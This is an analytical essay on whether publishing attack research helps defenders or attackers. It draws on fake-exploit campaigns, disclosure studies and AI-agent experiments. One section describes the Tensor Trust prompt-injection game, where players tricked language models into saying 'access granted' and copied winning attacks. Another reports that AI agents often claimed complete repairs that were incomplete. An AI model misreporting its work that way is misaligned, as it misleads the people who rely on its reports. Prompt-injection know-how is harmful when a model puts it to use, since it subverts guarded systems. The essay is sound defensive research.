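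The Webrat campaign of late 2025 gives less support than it first seems to for the view that marginal readers are small defenders. *From cheats to exploits*, a Securelist article by the security company Kaspersky, describes 15 GitHub projects that spread Webrat, a program for spying on and controlling a computer. Kaspersky believes the criminals were targeting students and inexperienced security professionals, but it did not count victims. It reasoned that competent professionals run suspicious code on an isolated machine and that experienced researchers would recognise Webrat, which left the inexperienced as the likely targets.

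That reasoning applies to novice criminals as much as to students. Help Net Security's *Budding infosec pros and aspiring cyber crooks targeted with fake PoC exploits* (2025) similarly suggests that the campaign may also have been meant for criminals who wanted to add new exploits to their operations.

Fake exploits used as bait are generally weak evidence of who reads attack research. In *The Wild West of Proof of Concept Exploit Code (PoC)*, Vlad O and Daniel C (2024) analyzed a fake exploit for a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. It came with a list of 2.6 million internet addresses and a script for attacking them all. A defender would have little lawful use for that list, so the package looks designed for attackers. Yet they write that many security researchers, themselves included, turned their attention to the flaw, and that security teams now routinely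 download and test such code.

### Who the fake exploits miss

The sample of victims leaves out anyone who reads exploit code without running it. It may also miss people who run the code on an isolated machine, since they leave little that a thief could steal or an investigator could use to identify them. Many skilled attackers and defenders take these precautions, so leaving them out could bias the sample in either direction.

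A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 90% of identified victims are defenders and 10% are attackers. If both groups are equally likely to infect themselves, the same split holds for everyone who looked for the code. If attackers are half as likely to infect themselves, perhaps because they know the trick, there are really 20 attackers for every 90 defenders, and attackers are about 18% of the total. If they are twice as likely, perhaps because many are novices, there are only 5 for every 90, or about 5%. In general:

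attackers per defender among all seekers = attackers per defender among victims × (defenders' chance of infection ÷ attackers' chance of infection)

Nobody seems to have measured either chance.

A more recent campaign may have caught some of the careful readers. YesWeHack's *Don’t eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026), written with the security company Sekoia, describes malware aimed at researchers who study software flaws and at penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems. UT Austin RSOC's *The exploit was real. The trap was hiding in its dependencies* explains that the exploits worked and contained no malware themselves, but installed other software packages that did, so readers who checked only the exploit would have found nothing wrong. ThreatCluster's *ChocoPoC RAT Targets Vulnerability Researchers via Trojanized PoCs* (2026), a news summary, reports more than 2,400 downloads,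 but some of those may have been automatic, and the number doesn't separate defenders from attackers.

The fakes are also a small and unusual part of the exploit code on GitHub. In *SecurePoC*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) examined 20,423 distinct projects and judged 508 of them, about 2.5%, likely to be malicious. Criminals often choose flaws that are in the news. For example, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found a fake exploit for the file-compression program WinRAR that appeared four days after the flaw was publicly announced. So we can learn more from the victims about people who rush to the latest exploit than about people who study an older or more obscure one.

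This evidence also applies more to ordinary software security than to AI research. El Yadmani and colleagues explain that penetration testers must often prove to a client that a flaw is exploitable, so they have a professional reason to look for exploit code. Few clients would pay for a similar test of a new AI method. The readers of code released with an AI paper probably include fewer testers and more AI researchers, but nobody has used a comparable trap to find out.

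### Attackers who use published code

Decoy computers called honeypots provide evidence about attackers by recording the attacks that reach them. SC Media, a security news site, reports that the security company Trustwave ran a network of honeypots across six countries for six months. In February 2023, Fortinet fixed a critical flaw in its FortiNAC product, and researchers published exploit code the following week. Six days later, the honeypots recorded attacks. All the attackers Trustwave observed used modified versions of the published code.

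This is good evidence that attackers use published exploit code, and that some of them are marginal, since a group that already had its own exploit would have had less reason to adapt someone else's. But it can't show what share of readers are attackers. Trustwave collected data from more than 38,000 internet addresses, and one attacker can control thousands of addresses. Honeypots also mostly record indiscriminate attacks, so they are likely to miss skilled groups that choose their victims carefully.

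Paul Litvak (2020), then at the security company Intezer, looked at a wider range of attackers in *Advanced Pasta Threat*. He collected 129 publicly available hacking tools and searched malware samples and reports on past attacks for signs of them. He found that low-level criminals, elite financial gangs and state hacking groups all used the tools. The most popular included code for hiding one program inside another's memory, which attackers could easily copy into their own malware. Attackers rarely adopted tools that required deeper understanding, even clearly powerful ones.

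Litvak's result fits the idea of a Goldilocks zone, but it also shows that state groups use public tools. Many of these groups could have written the tools themselves and presumably used the public ones to save time. Counting every group that uses a public tool would therefore overstate the number of marginal attackers. His method also can't detect an attacker who learns from a tool and then writes something different.

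The difficulty that put attackers off complex tools also affects defenders, and it may be shrinking. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025), eight security experts tried to reproduce 150 software flaws from published reports, many of which included exploit code. They could reproduce only 42 (28%) directly, mainly because details were missing and the right version of the software was hard to set up. When the researchers combined information from several sources and used language models to fill gaps and diagnose errors, the share rose to 78.7%. Many people who download exploit code may therefore be unable to use it as it stands, but fewer will be stuck if they have a capable AI model to help. The experiment tested ordinary software flaws, however, and AI methods that require costly computing equipment to reproduce may remain inaccessible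 for longer.

### Attackers who read papers

A paper without code is harder to use, and there is less evidence that attackers read papers at all. The best-known argument that attackers mostly ignore papers is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022). Much academic work on fooling AI systems uses gradients, which show what small change to an input would most alter the system's answer. The paper argues that real attackers use simpler tricks. In one of its case studies, fraudsters got fake login pages past an image-based detector by methods such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

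In 2019, security researchers at the company Endgame described, in Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, a program they had published that learned to alter malicious files so that an AI-based detector would miss them. They thought attackers would need a lot of effort to make it work in practice and had easier ways to avoid detection. They worried more about GPT-2, because they assumed that states could rebuild it while "script kiddies" could not. This reflects the view that publication mainly helps weak attackers, but they had no data on who would use the model.

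Both arguments are about what attackers use, not what they read. An attacker might read a paper on gradient-based attacks, decide the method is too much trouble, and go back to a simpler one such as blurring logos. The 2022 argument also predates the widespread use of chatbots and AI agents. People can attack these systems with ordinary sentences, so readers may be able to copy a successful attack straight from a paper. That attackers ignored difficult mathematics in 2022 is therefore weak evidence that they would ignore such a paper now.

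There is some later evidence that state hackers read technical work. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had closed accounts belonging to five such groups. One group linked to China, which security companies call Salmon Typhoon, had used OpenAI's models to translate technical papers. Another, linked to North Korea, had used them to understand publicly known software flaws. OpenAI did not say which papers Salmon Typhoon had translated, so they may have had nothing to do with attacks on AI. Download figures would not identify a group like this as attackers.

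The most famous evidence that attackers learn from their opponents' publications comes from al-Qaeda. In 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that the group had used. *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004), his account of its contents, describes an April 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how easy they were to make.

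The memo supports Bostrom's point about drawing attention to ways of doing harm. Al-Qaeda learned from public warnings what to look for, and Zawahiri then read a book on the subject and asked a colleague to find the works it cited. But he also thought finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to start a weapons programme.

It is hard to generalise from one document that happened to survive. Other groups may have heard the same warnings, ignored them and had no reason to write a memo about it. The warnings also reached far more people than a scientific paper does, because they came through politicians and the press. The closest equivalent in AI would be a widely reported announcement that a new model can do something dangerous, which could reach many attackers who would never open the technical paper behind it.

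### How many readers could be attackers

The evidence is compatible with attackers making up anywhere from less than 1% to about 40% of the readers of exploit code, though both limits are rough judgements. The low figure is possible because a few gangs could account for all the attacks that Trustwave's honeypots recorded, even if thousands of defenders had downloaded the same code. The high figure assumes that a quarter of the people MUT-1244 caught were attackers, which would still fit Datadog's statement that they were mostly security professionals and other people looking for exploit code. If attackers were also half as likely as defenders to infect themselves, they would make up 40% of everyone who looked for the code.

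There could be more than 100 defenders for every attacker, or only 1.5. Many plausible break-even ratios fall within that range, so the same evidence could support either publishing a piece of code or withholding it. The ratio for code released with AI papers could fall outside the range, because none of the samples covers people who read that code.

Attackers probably make up at most a few per cent of a paper's direct readers, and many papers may have none. But if 500 people read a paper closely and ten of them work for state hacking units, attackers are 2% of those readers, and the available evidence would not reveal them.

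Even if only 2% of readers are attackers, that could matter more than it sounds, because many of the other readers may not be defenders. Academics often read a paper to write another one, and may never use it to protect anybody. If 450 of 500 readers are in that position, the rest are 10 attackers and 40 defenders, or four defenders for every attacker.

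## What readers do with an attack once it is published

A person who reads about an attack can use it to repair their own system, attack someone else's, or both. Researchers can seldom observe this choice, but they could in Tensor Trust, an online game launched in 2023, because its players had reasons to do both and its designers released a record of the attacks. Chen and colleagues used that record to find out what players did with attacks that had hit them.

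### A game in which players could repair or attack

Each player owned a virtual bank account guarded by a language model, usually GPT-3.5 Turbo. The owner wrote instructions meant to make the model say "access granted" only to someone who entered a secret code. Other players tried to get in by prompt injection, which means sending text that leads a model to ignore its instructions. If the model replied with exactly "access granted", the attacker took 5% or 10% of the balance. The owner could then open an attack history showing the full text of every attack on the account and whether it had worked, so each attack was in effect published to its victim alone.

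The record contains 563,349 attacks from June 2023 to February 2024. About 148,000 of them were trials that players ran on their own defences or in a practice area. Attacks on other players succeeded 7.9% of the time.

The most active players both receive and launch the most attacks, so simply counting how often players reused attacks would be misleading. Chen and colleagues instead matched each attack text a player received for the first time with up to five others that attackers had sent to similar accounts in the previous 24 hours. The player had never used these other texts and did not receive them in the following two weeks. The researchers then checked which of the texts the player used against other people within a week.

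Players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of the matched texts. They reused only 0.7% of the attacks that had failed. They mostly ignored near misses, in which the model began its reply with "access granted" but added more text, so the attacker won nothing. When players reused a successful attack in the first two weeks, they did so within a day 81% of the time.

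The 0.03% figure is unusual because it estimates what people would have done without the knowledge. Hardly any players would have used a given text without receiving it, so nearly everyone who reused one was a marginal reader of that text. They were less clearly marginal readers of the technique, since many texts were near-copies of others. Even when players received a kind of attack they had never used, they had already received a close variant 47% of the time.

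Owners who came back within a week of a break-in also changed their defence 78% of the time. To see whether the changes worked, Chen and colleagues tracked later attacks that were near-copies of the one that had got in. After the change, the success rate of these attacks fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the victim than against other accounts over the same periods. Only 203 break-ins had enough later attacks for this comparison, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 36 points, so the repairs evidently helped, but it is hard to say how much.

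Some of the 78% was probably ordinary tinkering. Owners changed their defence within a day after 17% of break-ins, counting in the total those whose owners never returned. But a break-in raised the chance of a change within a day by only 3.3 percentage points compared with an attack that the same player had repelled. Players could also read the attacks they repelled and may have learned from them, but many would probably have changed something that day anyway.

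Reuse came mainly from players who were already attacking. Players who had attacked nobody in the previous week were only 0.4 points more likely to reuse a successful attack than a failed one, while the difference was 17.4 points for those who had launched 50 or more attacks. Losing money to an attack changed which text players used when they attacked, but did not make them more likely to start attacking. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six made their first attack with a text they had received.

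If readers of real attack research behave similarly, publishing it will help existing attackers more than it creates new ones. The al-Qaeda memo about biological and chemical weapons fits this pattern, because the group was already planning attacks when it got the idea for a new method from its enemies' warnings.

Copied attacks, meaning texts that attackers had received before they first used them, also worked better. They succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to try, and made up 8.9% of attacks but 23.2% of successful break-ins. Much of this advantage comes from selection, since players copied the attacks that had worked on them. An AI paper that prints many attack texts with their success rates gives readers the same selection, so an attacker doesn't have to test the bad ones.

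### Why the game doesn't give a ratio of defenders to attackers

The 78% and 10% figures measure different things, so they don't show that there were nearly eight defenders for every attacker. The 78% covers only the 27% of break-ins whose owner returned within a week, and it counts any change to the defence, for whatever reason. The 10% covers all successful attacks, including those on accounts whose owners probably never saw the text, and it counts only copies that were exact apart from capital letters and spacing.

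Chen and colleagues also report the two responses on the same basis, counting near-copies as reuse.

| Within a week of a break-in, the owner | All break-ins | Owner returned |
|---|---|---|
| Put a changed defence in place | 21% | 78% |
| Tested the attack on their own defence | 12% | 42% |
| Used the attack on other players | 12% | 45% |

On this basis there were fewer than two repairs for every reuse. Even this isn't a ratio of defenders to attackers, because the same person often did both. The 78% and 45% add up to 123%, so at least 23% of the break-ins with a returning owner led to both a repair and a reuse.

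The ratio also doesn't measure which response mattered more. A player who changed their defence protected one account, but one who copied the text could send it to as many accounts as they liked. Only a third of the cases of reuse included an attack on the player who had first sent the text. In the rest, the text went only to players who had no part in the original attack.

The players chose to join a game in which attacking was permitted, earned points and carried no risk of prison. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the 45% about how many readers of a security paper would turn to crime, except that the real share must be far lower. Repair was also unusually easy, because an owner could rewrite a few sentences and the change took effect immediately, while a hospital has to wait for an update and then find somebody to install it. The record also doesn't show who opened their attack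 history, and the language models date from 2023.

The game's results on how quickly and selectively people copy plain-language attacks are more likely to carry over to published AI research. Copying such an attack takes no programming skill, and 64% of reuses in the game repeated the original character for character. A paper that prints working prompt injections is more like the game's attack history than a difficult mathematics paper is.

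Chen and colleagues suggest two ways to keep the benefit while reducing the copying. A system could describe the technique without showing the full text, or show the text only after the owner has changed the defence. They offer these as ideas to test, because readers may still learn the technique from a description, and withholding the text may slow repairs.

### Attacks before and after a flaw becomes public

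Outside a game, researchers can rarely follow individual readers, but they can count attacks on a software flaw before and after it becomes public and try to work out how much of the change is due to disclosure.

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched the security company Symantec's records from 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited a flaw before anyone had announced it. They found 18 such flaws that became public between 2008 and 2011. Attackers had been using them for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw.

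Before disclosure, attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. The increase in attacks after disclosure looks like what would happen if disclosure armed many marginal attackers, but its size depends partly on a change in how the researchers measured attacks. They counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus alarms afterwards.

The original attackers may also account for some of the rise. An attacker with a secret exploit has a reason to use it sparingly, because each use risks revealing it. Once the flaw is public, that reason disappears, and the attacker can use the exploit on everyone who hasn't yet fixed the flaw. The number of different malicious files rose by a factor of at least 183, and Bilge and Dumitras doubt that attackers repackaging their own files could explain the largest increases. They think it more likely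 that other attackers also copied proven exploits into their own malware.

They also found that, of the flaws in their data that attackers eventually exploited, 42% were first exploited within 30 days of disclosure. This figure leaves out flaws that were never exploited, so it isn't the share of all newly published flaws that come under attack within a month.

All the flaws in that study became public, so it has no comparison group. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws announced to everyone immediately with flaws first reported privately. The data came from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of known attacks. The systems belonged to 960 firms and produced 2.4 billion alerts, according to Mitra and Ransbotham's article for LSE Business Review.

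Compared with private reporting, immediate disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the firms, and it raised the risk of a first attack. But the total number of attacks was about the same under both policies, because attacks on immediately disclosed flaws also ended sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra infer that defenders put countermeasures in place faster, so attackers moved on to other flaws. They explicitly decline to conclude that private reporting is better.

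The researchers compared earlier with later publication, since the privately reported flaws also became public in the end. Their comparison can't show what would have happened if the finders had kept quiet for good. Finders may also have chosen immediate disclosure for different kinds of flaw than they reported privately, although the researchers observed both policies across a wide range of firms.

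The same number of attacks can do more harm if they come early, because an early attack is more likely to find a computer that nobody has repaired. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, which tracked 18,000 flaws, found that organisations took about a month after the release of a patch (a software update that repairs a flaw) to fix half of the affected machines.

Suppose the share of unrepaired machines keeps halving every month. If attackers make 1,000 attempts three months after the patch, an eighth of the machines are still unrepaired and 125 attempts can succeed. If they make the same 1,000 attempts after one month, half the machines are unrepaired and 500 can succeed. Disclosure that moves the attacks from three months to one does four times the damage, unless it also speeds up repairs. If repairs speed up enough that the unrepaired share halves every ten days,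 an eighth of the machines are unrepaired after a month, and 125 attempts can again succeed.

In this simple model, if attacks come three times as early, repairs must be three times as fast to keep the harm constant. Ransbotham and Mitra's finding that attacks ended sooner suggests that repairs sped up, but alerts record attempts and don't show how many reached a vulnerable machine.

Immediate disclosure also did more harm in periods when people reported many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately target these periods because security staff are overloaded. If AI tools lead to many more reports, much of the year could become a busy period, and the same publication would then do more harm than in 2015.

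A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* reports that, on average, flaws drew more attacks after a patch existed than while they were secret or public but unpatched. One explanation is that software makers hurry to patch the flaws that attackers want most. Another is that attackers study the patch to find the flaw, as Bilge and Dumitras say they sometimes do. The invented paper about software updates would let less skilled attackers do this. Telling software makers about the paper in advance would help them prepare but would not remove the danger, because its method works on every later patch.

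### When working exploit code is public

Someone who publishes exploit code gives readers an attack they can run, rather than only telling them where to look for a flaw. The largest studies of what happens next come from Cyentia Institute, a research firm, in partnership with Kenna Security, which sells software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first. Kenna supplied much of the data, and a finding that public exploit code predicts attacks is good for its business.

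Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* examined 94,597 flaws and found that attackers were seven times as likely to exploit a flaw if someone had published exploit code for it. Kenna Security's *How a Private Dust-Up Over Publicizing Exploits Became Very Public* reports that about 85% of all exploitation involves flaws with published exploit code.

These figures probably overstate the effect of releasing exploit code, because people write it for flaws that attackers would choose anyway. Dang and colleagues found public exploit code for only 21.1% of 234,982 flaws. By one current scoring system, it existed for about 4% of low-severity flaws and 14% of critical ones. It existed for 44% of code injection flaws, which are often easy to exploit and very damaging. Attackers also favor severe flaws that are easy to exploit, so public code and attacks would often occur together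 even if no attacker read the code.

Cyentia's later work examined timing, which is more informative. In the sixth volume, attackers gained an average advantage of 47 days when exploit code came out before the patch. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?*, the press release for that volume, acknowledged that publication might instead reveal attacks that were already going on unseen, because security companies may use the code to write rules that recognise them.

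Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction V7* then treated earlier detection and earlier exploitation as separate hypotheses, using Kenna's data on how nearly 500 organisations had found and repaired flaws. In its summary of the volume, Cyentia reports that exploitation shifted by an average of 98 days when exploit code appeared before the patch, and concludes that releasing code so early harms defenders.

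The conclusion fits the data, but other causes could contribute. A researcher may publish code early because attackers are already using the flaw, or because the flaw is dangerous and the software maker has ignored warnings about it. In either case, attacks would have started early even without the publication. The result also applies only to code released before a patch. According to the sixth volume, defenders usually have the advantage once a patch exists, because they fix half their machines in about a month, while exploitation takes two and a half months to reach half its peak.

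The comparison between exploit code released before and after a patch may be the most useful part of this work for AI research. Some AI attacks use flaws that a developer can fix, as in ordinary software. But a paper may describe a way to manipulate language models for which nobody has a reliable fix, and publishing that is more like releasing exploit code before the patch.

Published code also often fails to work as given. Experts who tried to reproduce flaws for Dang and colleagues succeeded much more often when the published report included a program. With a program, they reproduced 34 of 83 flaws immediately and never managed to reproduce only four. When the report gave only steps to carry out by hand, they reproduced 8 of 67 immediately and never reproduced 28.

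Leaving out the program therefore holds back many users, among both defenders and attackers. Defenders may face the larger obstacles, however. In 22 of the 32 cases that the experts never solved, they couldn't set up the vulnerable software, often because the old version was no longer available. Someone who writes detection rules needs a copy to test them on, while an attacker can try the code on a victim who is still running the software.

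Attackers can quickly put working exploit code to use. In December 2025, they targeted more than 50 organisations within hours of the release of exploit code for React2Shell, according to *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, an SC Media opinion piece by Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7. React2Shell is a critical flaw in React Server Components, which many developers use to build websites.

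McKee nevertheless argues for publishing exploit code. He accepts that it makes attacks more likely, because unskilled attackers can run programs they don't understand. But he says skilled attackers will write their own exploits for any valuable flaw, and defenders who have never seen an exploit can't test whether their protections work. He adds that security companies can now give published code to an AI model and, within seconds, get rules for detecting the attack.

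Those rules could be worth more than many individual repairs, because one company can send them to thousands of customers. But they must arrive in time, and here the organisations under attack had only hours. McKee doesn't count the organisations that the React2Shell code helped to protect. The 50 victims don't show how much harm the code added either, because some of the attackers might have built an exploit without it a few days later, from the announcement or the patch.

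### Whether AI agents attack or repair more easily

As people hand more of this work to AI agents, a paper's effect will depend more on the abilities of those agents than on those of its readers. If agents can turn a paper into an attack more easily than into a repair, attackers will gain more from it.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested this on flaws that agents could not look up. They built five software environments. Four contained flaws they had investigated, including some they had reported privately that nobody had yet patched. The fifth was a variant of a protocol that they had constructed. They gave seven agent systems matching tasks, either to exploit a flaw or to repair it, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1. A repair had to stop the attack and keep the program working.

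| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Systems scored higher on repair than on attack in two environments, and higher on attack in the other three. In two of those three, no system earned any credit for a repair. The researchers warn that the attack and repair scores are not on a common scale, and they chose software they knew well, so five environments can't establish a general rule. But the results do show that the knowledge needed to exploit a flaw is sometimes far from enough to fix it.

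Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 on attacks and 0.22 on repairs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the same on repairs but only 0.04 on attacks. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, both did better at attack than at repair. A small defender and a gang who read the same paper might therefore get different results partly because they use different models.

A second test comes closer to giving both sides the same publication. For 209 flaws that were already public, the agents received the same technical details of the crash and had to either reproduce it or prevent it. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 167 and 120. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly better at repair, with 161 attacks and 175 repairs, though that difference could be due to chance. The attacks only had to trigger the flaw, and taking over a computer usually takes more work.

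The researchers also varied how much they told the agents. Telling them where in the program the flaw was raised the average repair score in three of the five environments and made no difference in the other two. In a smaller experiment with GPT-6 Sol, the same hints improved one of nine repairs. Of seven attacks, one improved, two got worse and four stayed the same. This is weak evidence that extra detail helps defenders more than attackers, because the samples are too small to rely on and a published method contains much more than the location of a flaw.

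Stopping the known attack was often not enough. After a defending agent had blocked the original exploit, the researchers tried others, and at least one succeeded in 92 of 524 tests. In some of those tests, the agent had not finished its work. In a separate experiment, agents took turns attacking and defending, and the attacker could read each new repair. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code.

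That last result doesn't mean that attackers got around 98% of working repairs, because the attacker also won if the repair broke the program or failed to build. The rounds also continued from one another, and the researchers examined only five in detail. The result does suggest that attackers can learn something from a published fix, just as they can from a patch.

Agents also tended to overstate what they had done. On the nonpublic flaws, they reported a complete repair in 12 cases with known scores, but nine of those repairs were incomplete. A security department with experts could catch such mistakes, but the only IT employee of a small hospital might reasonably believe the agent and stop working on the flaw.

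All these experiments measured agents working alone, so they don't show how much an agent helps a person. They also end when the agent produces a repair, which small organisations are often slow to install.

### Which terms of the calculation the evidence fixes

None of these studies counts how many defenders and attackers read a publication, although most arguments about marginal readers start from those numbers. Tensor Trust comes closest to measuring the share of readers who are marginal, though only for exact texts, since hardly any players used the matched texts they hadn't received. It also suggests that already active attackers do nearly all the copying. The share of them who act on a real publication could be higher than in the game because real attacks pay more, or lower because they carry more risk.

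Studies of whole populations avoid estimating each term separately, since a comparison of total losses with and without publication would make that unnecessary. Mitra and Ransbotham's comparison comes closest, though it counts attempted attacks instead of losses and compares early publication with late. Nobody has estimated the benefit as directly, which would require counting the break-ins prevented by something a defender had read.

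The evidence bears mostly on the average loss each attacker causes, which depends heavily on whether a repair exists and how quickly people install it. In the example with 10,000 readers, publication broke even at 120 defenders for every attacker. If publication brings attacks forward from the third month after a patch to the first and repairs don't speed up, each attacker does four times the damage, and the break-even ratio rises to 480. If repairs also become three times as fast, the ratio stays at 120. A paper with the same mix of readers could therefore be safe to publish a few months after the patch but harmful to publish on the day the patch comes out.

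## What small defenders can do with published research

The speed of repairs depends partly on what small defenders can do after reading a paper. Students have time but usually nothing to protect. Small companies often have too few people to protect everything they need to. An open-source maintainer can protect thousands of users with a single fix but may have fifty other flaws to repair. Some smaller governments find new flaws themselves, while others mainly pass on warnings from abroad.

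### Students

A student who reads the invented paper about software updates can protect little more than a laptop. Most of the benefit comes later, if the student takes a job in security and still remembers something useful. Nobody seems to have tracked whether students who read attack research go on to defend systems, so the size of this benefit is a guess.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe a shortage of security staff in many countries and expect it to grow. They argue that if attacks increased in many industries at once, companies might have money for security but nobody to hire. By helping to train one more specialist, a paper could then protect a company that had never heard of it.

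But a method that a first-year student learns may be obsolete by graduation. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 finding that people who hunt for software flaws lose their relevance after about three years on average. General skills last longer, and students can learn many of them from old attacks on flaws that software makers have since fixed. Old attacks also help criminals much less than new ones do. Training is therefore a fairly weak reason to publish a new attack on ordinary software. It may be a better reason in AI security, where there are fewer old attacks to learn from.

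Some students will use what they learn to attack. Murphy and Stone point out that well-paid software jobs reward many of the same skills and keep people out of crime, but crime is more tempting in places without much of a technology industry. People also change sides. Marcus Hutchins, a former malicious hacker, greatly limited the damage from the 2017 WannaCry attack, which encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. He had no connection to the victims. One skilled outsider can evidently protect many people, though one famous case isn't evidence of how often that happens.

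Students can also protect other people immediately by finding and reporting flaws in widely used software, but only if their reports are good. The file-transfer project curl stopped paying for reports in January 2026 because it was receiving so many poor ones written with AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, though nobody has worked out how many came from students.

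### Small companies

Murphy and Stone are mainly concerned with "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. They argue that these organisations have been fairly safe because there are far more vulnerable companies than people trained to attack them, and a criminal won't spend a week breaking into a company that isn't worth the time. AI reduces the work each attack takes, so more companies become worth attacking. It also lets attackers exploit newly announced flaws sooner, so a company that catches up with today's best patching times may still be too slow.

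This was a forecast in August 2025, and the part about speed has held up well. In June 2026, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, described a report by Anthropic's security team that the company's Mythos Preview model had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. The prediction that more companies would become targets is less certain. Saxe's observation that AI tools had not produced a visible surge in break-ins counts against it so far.

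Murphy and Stone cite UK government figures from 2025 as evidence that many companies lag. Only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The share that installs updates within two weeks could be higher or lower than 32%, because some companies with a policy may not follow it and some without one may update automatically.

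Small companies that pay a service provider to run their computers may still get patches late. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports a survey by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. In the simple model where the share of unrepaired machines halves every month, only 12.5% remain after three months. If 45% of machines were still unrepaired by then, the share would be halving every 2.6 months, and 77% would be open to attack a month after the patch instead of 50%. ENISA counted providers, not machines, so this is only a rough guide to how much the delay could matter.

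In Murphy and Stone's two main cases, the victims could have known what to do. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack. A researcher published a demonstration of the exploit about a month after the patch, so anyone who installed the patch within that month was protected before either the demonstration or the attack.

The other case is Equifax, an American credit reporting agency. On 6 March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a free tool that Equifax used to build web applications, announced a critical flaw. The Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, which told its staff and finished patching within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax shut the application down on 30 July. An audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory of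 the company's systems and automatic patching tools, but Equifax had not put either in place.

Equifax was a large company with a security chief and an IT department. It had been warned about the flaw, and another paper about it would hardly have helped the company find the application it had forgotten. A small company without an IT department may have fewer applications to track, but also nobody whose job is to track them.

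Extra knowledge can leave a weak defender worse off. Murphy and Stone summarise a 2019 model by Garfinkel and Dafoe in which more investment by both sides tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but a system has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough may find them all.

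To see how this works, suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share *p* of them. The flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses number, on average,

100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If attackers and defenders each independently find 10% of 100 flaws, about nine are exposed, meaning that attackers find them and defenders don't. If a published method raises both rates to 20%, the number of exposed flaws rises to 16. But if both sides already find 80% and the method raises them to 90%, the number falls from 16 to nine. The same publication can therefore help a well-funded software company and hurt a small one. Murphy and Stone add that many trailing-edge organisations don't respond to new threats at all, which leaves them worse off than defenders at the low end of the model.

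### Open-source maintainers

Among small defenders, maintainers can protect the most people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a free cryptography library used in billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate. wolfSSL's maintainers have since released a fix, which protects everyone who installs it, whether or not they understand the flaw.

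The difficulty for small defenders is finding the time. Anthropic has been using its models to look for flaws in open-source software and reporting them privately to maintainers. The Atlantic Council cited Anthropic's public dashboard as showing 1,596 reported flaws and only 97 patched. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, dates those figures to 22 May. Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on 2 November.

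| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Anthropic said in May that the number of patches was low because many reports were still within the 90 days it gives maintainers before publishing details, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded.

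By November, every report from the May total was at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, they would have covered only 39% of them. Recent reporting therefore can't be the only reason so many reports were unpatched, and much of the delay seems to come from slow repair.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed duplicates and some withdrawn reports from its November totals. If a quarter of the May reports had been duplicates, the share patched could be as high as 53%. Maintainers may also have made unannounced fixes that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm, so some may need no repair.

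Garrity gives another reason for caution in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, and he compared the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed ledger around September. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but he could find only 202 in the ledger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Part of the backlog is probably less urgent than Anthropic's early announcements suggested.

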